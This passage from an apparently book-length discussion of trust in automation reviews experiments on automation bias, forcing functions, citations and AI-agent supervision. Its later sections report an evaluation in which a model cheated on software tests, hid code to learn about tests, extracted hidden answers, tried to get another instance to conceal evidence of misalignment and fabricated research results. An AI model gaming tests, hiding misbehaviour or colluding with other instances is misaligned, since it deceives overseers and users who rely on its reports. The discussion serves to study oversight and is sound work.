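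The findings about understanding are also fragile. The researchers made 57 comparisons between 19 statements and three kinds of activity. Nine were significant, and about three would be expected to be significant by chance. The observers also did not record which interventions were necessary. A signaller who understands the system may leave it alone because she knows it is about to do the right thing, or she may leave it alone when she should have intervened. The results therefore connect understanding with how much signallers relied on the system, but not with whether that reliance was justified.

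### Training that includes failures

Letting operators see automation fail seems to work better than warning them that it can, as manuals and briefings often do. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by opening gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

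The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. Everyone then worked with it for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and another later, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
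| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Four in five people who were only warned were unprepared for the first missed fault. After that, the warned group did almost as well as the group whose training had included failures, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from one real failure. This is a good reason to include failures in training, where they do no harm.

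Training with missed alarms gave people better evidence. Someone who checks the oxygen gauge more often can see whether oxygen is falling, which is different from being more willing to declare a fault. The drawback was that people took about a third more readings per minute while also doing two other tasks.

However, the two groups checked diagnoses equally thoroughly. They opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed, and 74% of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did no extra checking while the aid was silent.

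People's doubts were therefore specific, which Lee and See would count as a virtue. But this also means that trainers have to include every kind of failure that matters, and they cannot easily cover one they have not thought of. If Daniel practises only on dangerous parcels that the aid has passed, he will learn to check passed parcels but may still trust the aid when it stops one.

### Access to the raw data

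In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a similar simulation to study the effects of an automation failure after training. Their 88 students had learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers had warned all of them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

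Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. In the longer sessions, the students with an early failure had opened 97% of the readings they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others had opened 92%, and the students with an early failure did not take significantly longer to decide. Since the readings would also have confirmed correct diagnoses, the early failure probably made students better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, rather than just more likely to reject them.

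The eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis show the limits of giving people raw data. Six had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, too, a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything that would have proved it wrong.

An employer who counts how often operators open a gauge may therefore be counting glances. Under the checking rule, these checks took effort but had almost no chance of catching an error. Requiring operators to write down what the gauge should read if the diagnosis is right, and then what it does read, might get them to compare the two.

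The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to report. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposing people to automation failures during training greatly reduced some errors, but a few well-trained people still made them.

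### Planted errors

After training, an employer can keep showing people failures by planting errors among the machine's real answers and removing them before they do harm. The early failure in Reichenbach and colleagues' study was much like a planted error, and its effect on checking lasted for the rest of a two-hour session.

Suppose the aid has improved to 4 errors a week and Daniel has adopted a stricter cut-off, so he flags about one error and one right answer. His manager then plants 16 more errors a week. Daniel meets 20 errors again, so returning to his old cut-off makes sense. He now flags two of the four real errors, eight of the planted ones and about ten right answers.

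He catches twice as many real errors, but only because his criterion has shifted. His sensitivity will improve only if the manager tells him which planted errors he missed and he learns something from them that also applies to real ones. If the planted errors are all of one kind, he may just get good at spotting planted errors.

The manager knows where the planted errors are, so she can see that Daniel catches half of them. She could not work this out from the real errors, because she never hears about most of the ones he misses.

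The calibration view and the costs view conflict over planted errors. Daniel sees 20 errors in 1,000 answers, so he will come to believe the aid is right about 98% of the time, when it is really right 99.6% of the time. On the calibration view, his employer has deliberately given him the wrong level of trust, but on the costs view that may be reasonable because it means finding one more weapon a week.

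### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Examples include aviation checklists and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which was right about three meals in four, offered suggestions. In one design, people gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without the line about confidence, and some had no AI.

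| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions without changing overall accuracy, so people must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They followed right suggestions about 5 points less often and wrong ones 16 points less often, so they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though from a very low starting level. Treating these shares as acceptance rates gives a *d′* of about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it.

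When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing made no difference to results averaged across the meals, but it would help if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than ignoring a right one.

It is also unclear why the designs worked. The three did not differ significantly, even though only one required people to commit to an answer, which suggests that commitment was not the important part. A delay or an extra click may be enough to make some people look at the picture for themselves.

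Forcing mostly helped the people who needed it least, those who enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait, called *need for cognition*. Among people who scored high, forcing raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% on meals where the AI was wrong. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's biased recommendations, particularly on participants with a low need for cognition. People who are made to pause may still not think about the recommendation, and thinking about it will not help them much if they have nothing to compare it with.

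The type of question users are asked may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps behind it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider how the result would change if one of the steps were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

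Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, and may have been worse. Participants thought imagining a different step was more helpful, however, so a company that chose between the two exercises by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

One possible reason is that users can check an assumption against something outside the plan. If the plan assumes that all the reviews are of the same product, they can look at the reviews to find out. Imagining a different step may not show whether the original step was mistaken. Still, the questions may also have made people reject more good drafts.

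### Warning users when their reliance looks wrong

Most of these designs are always on, so people get used to them, and watching a constant display adds to their workload. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a more recent approach in which the system notifies the user only when there is a reason to.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, gave a rule for doing this. Let *P*<sub>auto</sub> be the chance that the machine does a task correctly and *P*<sub>man</sub> the chance that the user does. The user overtrusts the machine if she believes it is better at the task than she is when in fact

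*P*<sub>man</sub> > *P*<sub>auto</sub>.

Okamura and Yamada infer what a user believes from what she does, since nobody can observe her beliefs. If she hands the task to the machine, they assume she trusts it more than herself. She may only be busy, or in the habit of using it, but a warning could be useful in those cases too.

In a test of the rule, 116 people guided a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone look for potholes or check the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. A warning appeared if someone used the drone in bad weather after doing so at least once at the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red triangle, a falling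 tone, a written message or a drone with cartoon eyes, depending on the group.

People who got no warning kept using the drone when they should have stopped, even though the indicator was in front of them the whole time. Those who got warnings changed their behavior, and one warned group had significantly higher sensitivity than the group without warnings.

This is a better result than most, but it concerns when to use the drone, not which of its reports to believe. At ten foggy checkpoints, the drone would make about five mistakes, while a person who is right 75% of the time would make two or three. So a participant who switched would find more potholes without getting any better at spotting the drone's errors. The experiment also tested only overtrust, so it doesn't show whether similar warnings would help people return to a machine they had stopped relying on too soon.

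Later systems try to predict whether a warning will affect what the user does. The Predictive Reliance Calibrator, or Pred-RC, estimates how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue about the machine's confidence, then compares the two estimates to decide whether to show the cue. Such a system could skip the warning when Daniel was going to open the parcel anyway.

All these methods need an estimate of how well the machine is performing. In the drone experiment, the researchers knew the machine's reliability because they had set it themselves. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver detected that it had lost its satellites, so a designer could have made it sound an alarm every time an officer took a position from it. But an aid that a smuggler has fooled can't warn anyone, because it hasn't detected the error. If a machine can detect that it is performing badly, the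 designer should also consider whether it should still give answers.

### Mistrust signatures and probing

When a machine cannot detect its own failure, the user has to notice it. Hoffman and colleagues use the term *mistrust signatures* for signs that a system may not be reliable in the current situation. The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver could have been such a sign if the officers had known what they meant. For Daniel, a sign might be a batch of 100 items in which the aid stops nothing.

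Signs like this are rarely conclusive. The aid will stop nothing in about 7% of ordinary batches, so if Daniel handles ten batches a week, he will see the sign by chance about twice every three weeks. If he goes back to sorting by hand each time, he will be relying on the aid less for no good reason. The sign is useful if it leads him to investigate.

Hoffman and colleagues propose that operators should be able to probe a system to test their trust in it. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 5% chance that the aid, which normally stops 80% of dangerous items, has started to pass anything packed in a coffee tin. He sends through three different dummy weapons in coffee tins, and the aid passes all three. If coffee tins made no difference and the three results were independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so he should now think there is about an 87% chance that his suspicion is right.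 Probing lets him learn this without waiting for three real weapons in coffee tins, which could take years.

Ruth could use probing to build a record on unusual items before she relies on the aid, and Daniel could use it to settle a suspicion. Probing should also improve discrimination, because it produces new evidence about a particular kind of case. But the benefit depends on which probes people choose, since someone who tries only items she expects the aid to get right will become more confident and learn very little.

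Nobody seems to have built a complete tool of this kind and tested whether it helps people rely on a machine at the right times, though researchers have tested some of its parts. The gauges in the spacecraft simulation let students check a diagnosis, but not invent a fault to see how the aid would diagnose it. The distorted skin pictures amounted to probes that the researchers had already run, and seeing the results changed people's judgements only slightly. Users might learn more from rotating a picture themselves and watching the answer change, but this would need to be tested separately.

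Some probes need no special tool. An officer of the *Royal Majesty* could have unplugged the GPS antenna while the ship was tied up in Bermuda and seen what the receiver displayed when it lost its signal, and how easy that was to miss.

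## AI assistants and agents: what users check and why

The screening aid does one job, so Ruth can eventually learn where it fails. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will attempt almost any job someone can describe. Suppose Ruth's employer gives her an assistant built on one, and in a single morning she asks it to draft an email, summarise a supplier's contract, explain a customs rule and write a spreadsheet formula. It may be nearly perfect at emails and poor at customs rules, with no sign of the difference on the screen.

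Calibrating her trust in the assistant would take months. To be 95% sure that it gets fewer than 2% of customs questions wrong, she would have to see about 149 right answers in a row. At five questions a week that is 30 weeks, and she would need separate records for contracts and spreadsheets. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. The new version could be better on average and still fail on questions the old one got right, so her 149 answers would be evidence about the old version.

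Daniel's method of looking for signs of error also works less well, because a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

### The gap between what a model knows and what users think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from the wording of a model's answer whether it is right. They showed 301 people a model's answers to difficult questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

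In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table shows how well people's confidence and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
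|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the bell curves of signal detection theory apply, the models' scores correspond to a *d′* of about 1 and the people's to between 0.3 and 0.4, which is only slightly better than people do at spotting lies. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

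In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer or gave a longer explanation. But long explanations left them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence).

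Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In these cases, people's judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to act on a warning that the model was unsure, though outside a laboratory they could have looked the answer up. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

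Current models are much stronger than these and make fewer errors on such questions, but their remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to see. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that models' confidence signals still mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure. It distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong, much as Ruth's question differs from Daniel's. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers, which would leave it answering fewer than 400 of 1,000 questions.

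### Citations and highlighted doubts

Assistants also give users signals that are easier to see than a change of wording, such as links to sources. A link offers the outside evidence needed to check an answer, but it can also reassure people who never open it.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw additions to the text, and all rated how much they trusted it.

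| Addition | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Links to valid sources | Raised it |
| Invented, broken or otherwise invalid links | Raised it about as much |
| Orange highlighting where the AI was unsure | Lowered it |
| Orange where it was unsure and green where it was sure | Lowered it, but less |
| A general explanation of how AI search works | No average effect |

Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw none, but they trusted text with bad links as much as text with good ones. Either they clicked without reading closely or too few of them clicked for a difference in trust to show.

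The highlighting result is more discouraging for anyone who wants assistants to admit doubt. People who saw highlighted text trusted it less, but they also clicked less and spent less time evaluating it. Doubt like Daniel's should make a person look longer, but these participants seem to have lost interest in the answer. However, they had no decision to make and nothing to lose if it was wrong.

Li and Aral deliberately kept the additions separate from the quality of the text, so their experiment shows how people react to highlighting but not whether accurate highlighting would help them find errors. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that it might. Both studies are compatible with the earlier finding that a line stating an AI's confidence made no significant difference to people choosing ingredients, since a signal can change what people believe about an answer without giving them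 a better answer.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded which participants checked the citations in a chatbot's answers. Participants asked a commercial chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and trust was lower among people who checked them. Opening a useless citation should lower trust, but people who already doubted the answer may also have been more likely to open it. Whether the doubt or the checking came first, the correlation fits Ferrario and Loi's idea of trust as not monitoring.

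### What knowledge workers check

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks in total and reported thinking critically during 59% of them.

Participants who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point on the confidence scale roughly halved the odds (coefficient −0.69), which would lower the chance from the average of 59% to about 42%. Participants were more likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's answer.

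People may be more confident in AI on easy tasks that need less thought, which could explain the headline result without complacency. The survey did not test whether the outputs were right, so it cannot show that anyone thought too little. The result for evaluation also fits the checking rule, because a person who can recognise a bad answer is more likely to catch an error and so gains more from checking.

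General trust in AI had no significant relation to critical thinking once the analysis included confidence about the particular task. This supports Lee and See's idea of specificity. These workers seem to have expected different things from the same tool on different tasks, and that distinction matters more with a general-purpose assistant than it did with a pump.

In their own words, 114 participants described comparing the AI's answer with an outside source or their own expertise. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 participants described checking the sources the AI had cited. Participants may have left things out, but the difference suggests that most workers do not check answers using links like those that raised trust in the search experiment.

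Stakes mattered too. Microsoft Research, where several of the survey's authors work, reports that people may review outputs less critically when they think a task is unimportant and more thoroughly when more depends on the outputs. Under the costs view, people should behave this way, provided that they judge the stakes correctly. A worker who thinks a contract summary is just a minor convenience will check it lightly, even if her manager is about to sign the contract because of it.

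### Developers who use tools they distrust

Programmers were among the first to use language models all day, and their employers can count every suggestion they accept. Some researchers, including some at companies that sell the tools, have treated a high acceptance rate as trust. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), Baltes, Speith and colleagues object that this ignores decades of research. A programmer may accept code because she is short of time or because accepting it is the quickest way to test it.

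Baltes and colleagues point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and adopt them anyway. Being able to test the code helps explain this, because it can make an assistant worth using even if a developer doesn't trust it. Suppose an assistant's code is wrong 30% of the time, writing it by hand takes an hour, and testing the assistant's version takes five minutes. If a programmer writes the code by hand whenever the test fails, the assistant still saves her 37 minutes on average.

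This depends on the test catching the errors. Code can pass every test and still have a security flaw. In law or medicine, verifying an answer may take nearly as much skill and time as producing it. When it does, a user with a low opinion of the assistant has good reason not to use it.

### From approving each step to watching for trouble

An AI *agent* can take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages, while an assistant that only answers questions leaves the user to act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which let it act without asking, and could interrupt it at any point.

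| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The newer users had run fewer than 50 sessions for the first figure and around 10 for the second. The auto-approval rate passed 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have become more like Daniel, relying on the agent while they watch for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, says, less favourably, that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both rates roughly doubled, but auto-approval rose by 20 percentage points and interruptions by only four.

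Interruptions could have risen without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people who approve actions by hand always interrupt 1% of turns and people on auto-approval always interrupt 21%. If the share on auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. One reason the two groups might differ is that someone who approves by hand can stop an action by refusing permission, while someone on auto-approval has to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals.

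Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than vigilance. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which would need more guidance no matter how closely they watched.

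Even a correct count of interruptions leaves out the errors that nobody interrupted. Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions may have been appropriate. To tell whether users were catching more or fewer harmful actions, researchers would need to know how many the agent attempted.

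Planting the errors solves that problem, and Anthropic later did this to test manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

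The testers used a practice system and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a programmer at work. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing permission requests with an automated check in a product it sells. Still, the testers did badly enough that a fair amount of extra care would not have made the result good. People who approve every step may appear to supervise closely but catch very little.

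In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether they check the requests, because a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which is better evidence that they are checking. Reading one plan takes less effort than reading 50 commands, and a mistake in the plan affects everything that follows. Some rejections will only mean that the user wanted something different, but the user still had to read the plan to know that.

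The evidence against approving every step is fairly good, but there is only weak evidence that experienced users watch effectively instead. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes the obvious next test, which would be to plant a dangerous action in an auto-approved session and see how many people notice it in time to interrupt. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people can watch a screen closely for that long.

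It can be reasonable to delegate more work without watching it closely. In an interview on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team recalls reading every permission request "extremely carefully" with an early model, and often refusing, then delegating more with each new model. Anthropic's economic research finds that people with more expertise in a subject get more work out of Claude for each instruction, perhaps because they know which jobs they can safely hand over and how to describe them.

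Product design affects all these figures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much an agent does alone, whatever it is capable of. Anthropic made such a choice on 14 August 2026, when it began replacing most permission requests with an automated check by default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Someone who now runs Claude Code without approving each step may have decided to trust it, or may never have opened the settings.

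### When the suspect is the system itself

Under Bobko and colleagues' definition, a suspicious person perceives that someone may intend harm. With the screening aid, the suspect was a smuggler, a hacker or the company that made the aid. Users of AI agents now have reports that might lead them to suspect the agent itself.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

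| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. This is a bigger problem for the calibration view than unreliability is. Ruth can match her trust to an aid that is right 70% of the time, but the evaluators cannot determine how capable the model is without deciding what counts as doing the task.

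METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The definition does not mention intent, and METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often cheating happens. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, however, reports that the model "tried to cover its tracks", which sounds like a description of a guilty person.

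The behaviour could arise without anyone intending to deceive, even if the agent has no wants at all. If developers train an agent by rewarding it whenever its code passes 20 tests, it can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by writing one that recognises the 20 tests and returns the expected answers. If the second is easier to find, training will strengthen it as it would any other successful method.

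Concealment is harder to explain as a simple shortcut. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation it was in. Those who explain such behaviour without assuming intent can reply that training that penalises the misbehaviour people detect may favour misbehaviour they don't. Concealment would then come from the same training process as the shortcuts, but would be no less dangerous to the user.

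Users can become suspicious without settling this question. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates trust in an AI's performance from moral trust, which includes judging whether it is sincere. Everett and colleagues argue that people judge AI morally even though some philosophers think trusting an AI makes no sense, because it has no goodwill to rely on. Bobko and colleagues' definition of suspicion also depends on what the user perceives, so Daniel could be fully suspicious of an agent that has no intentions.

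Daniel needs to know whether the agent's errors depend on his checks. Ordinary faults are as likely to appear in the parts of a program he tests as in the parts he doesn't, but an agent that has learned to satisfy tests will leave its errors in the parts the tests don't cover. Daniel can prepare for that by keeping some tests where the agent can't access them, whether he explains its behaviour by intent or by training. His explanation makes more difference to what else he looks for. If he thinks the agent means harm, he may search for sabotage in work that nobody scores, whereas if he thinks training is the cause, he has reason to look first at work where a score is easy to cheat.

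METR finds it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch tendencies that are more worrying. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to evade detection.

METR's reasoning is sound if the tests cannot distinguish an agent that has stopped cheating from one that hides it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that further training removes the cheating and a 20% chance that it only teaches the agent to hide it. If either would produce a clean record, a clean record does not change those chances. METR says that finding out which has happened requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a conventional test before release does not provide. METR's own test was limited in this way. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve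 the report, although METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published some aims for how their models should deal with uncertainty, candour and dependence, though they put the emphasis in different places.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise problems with people. Claude Code stops to ask a question over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent that asks more on hard tasks can detect difficulty, which is useful, but it may fail to flag the particular step it has got wrong.

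METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so that the model is under less pressure to conceal its intentions there. OpenAI was also fairly candid in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published with the model's limited first release. The trade publication R&D World reports that the card acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Investigators can read a written chain of thought, but ordinary users who receive only the finished answer don't benefit from it directly.

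Microsoft Research is more concerned with dependence. It warns that generative AI may weaken people's thinking and memory, and describes designing tools to "push, provoke, and expand" their reasoning. This approach depends on the user as well as the model. An assistant that met Anthropic's aim perfectly, by raising every real doubt and no others, might leave its users less practised at finding errors themselves.

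These aims can also conflict with selling the product. Highlighting doubtful passages lowered people's trust in AI search and their willingness to share its answers. Adding links raised both, even when the links didn't work. A company that judged its designs by users' trust would keep the links and drop the highlighting.

### Should a model invite checking?

Many assistants carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users choose which ones to check. A suggestion to check an answer is useful if the assistant makes it more often when the answer is wrong.

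Current models could do this moderately well. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as GPT-4o's did. If it flags enough answers to include 80 of the errors, it will also flag about 360 right ones. Ruth can then check 440 answers instead of 1,000, but 20 errors will remain among the 560 she doesn't check. Whether she can accept that depends on how serious an error would be for her, which she can usually judge better than the assistant can.

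A good invitation to check would also make checking easier. If the assistant writes "I took the delivery date from clause 4, but clause 9 may override it", Ruth knows which clauses to read, whereas with "Please verify this" she has to work out how to check. She doesn't need to believe the assistant, because she can see in the contract whether it is right. Such a message resembles the questions about a plan's assumptions that reduced overreliance in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. It could still fail as citations do, if the mention of a clause reassures people so much that they don't read it.

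All this assumes that the assistant reports its doubts accurately. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic models claimed to be with how altruistically they behaved in tests. Three-quarters of them overstated their altruism, and on average the claims were 11.9 percentage points too high. The gap ranged from 33 points too high to 17 points too low, so users can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Judging one's own altruism is very different from judging whether a date in a contract is right, so the study is only weak evidence of how well a model judges its own answers. It does show that a model's description of itself needs testing like any other output.

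An unreliable report of confidence can still help Ruth decide where to look first, but the lack of a warning doesn't prove that an answer is right. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted their positions from the GPS, so their chart agreed with the GPS. An assistant will often agree with itself for the same reason, because its check comes from the same source as its answer. Asking a second copy of the model is not much better if it tends to make the same mistakes. According to METR's report, one instance may also try to enlist another in hiding what it did.

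Suppose Daniel asks an agent to repair the program that records stopped parcels, and the agent reports that all the tests passed. He could check by running the tests himself, along with a few the agent has never seen, and then putting a real parcel through and looking for it in the record. This would be better than asking the agent whether it is sure, because it would probably say yes.
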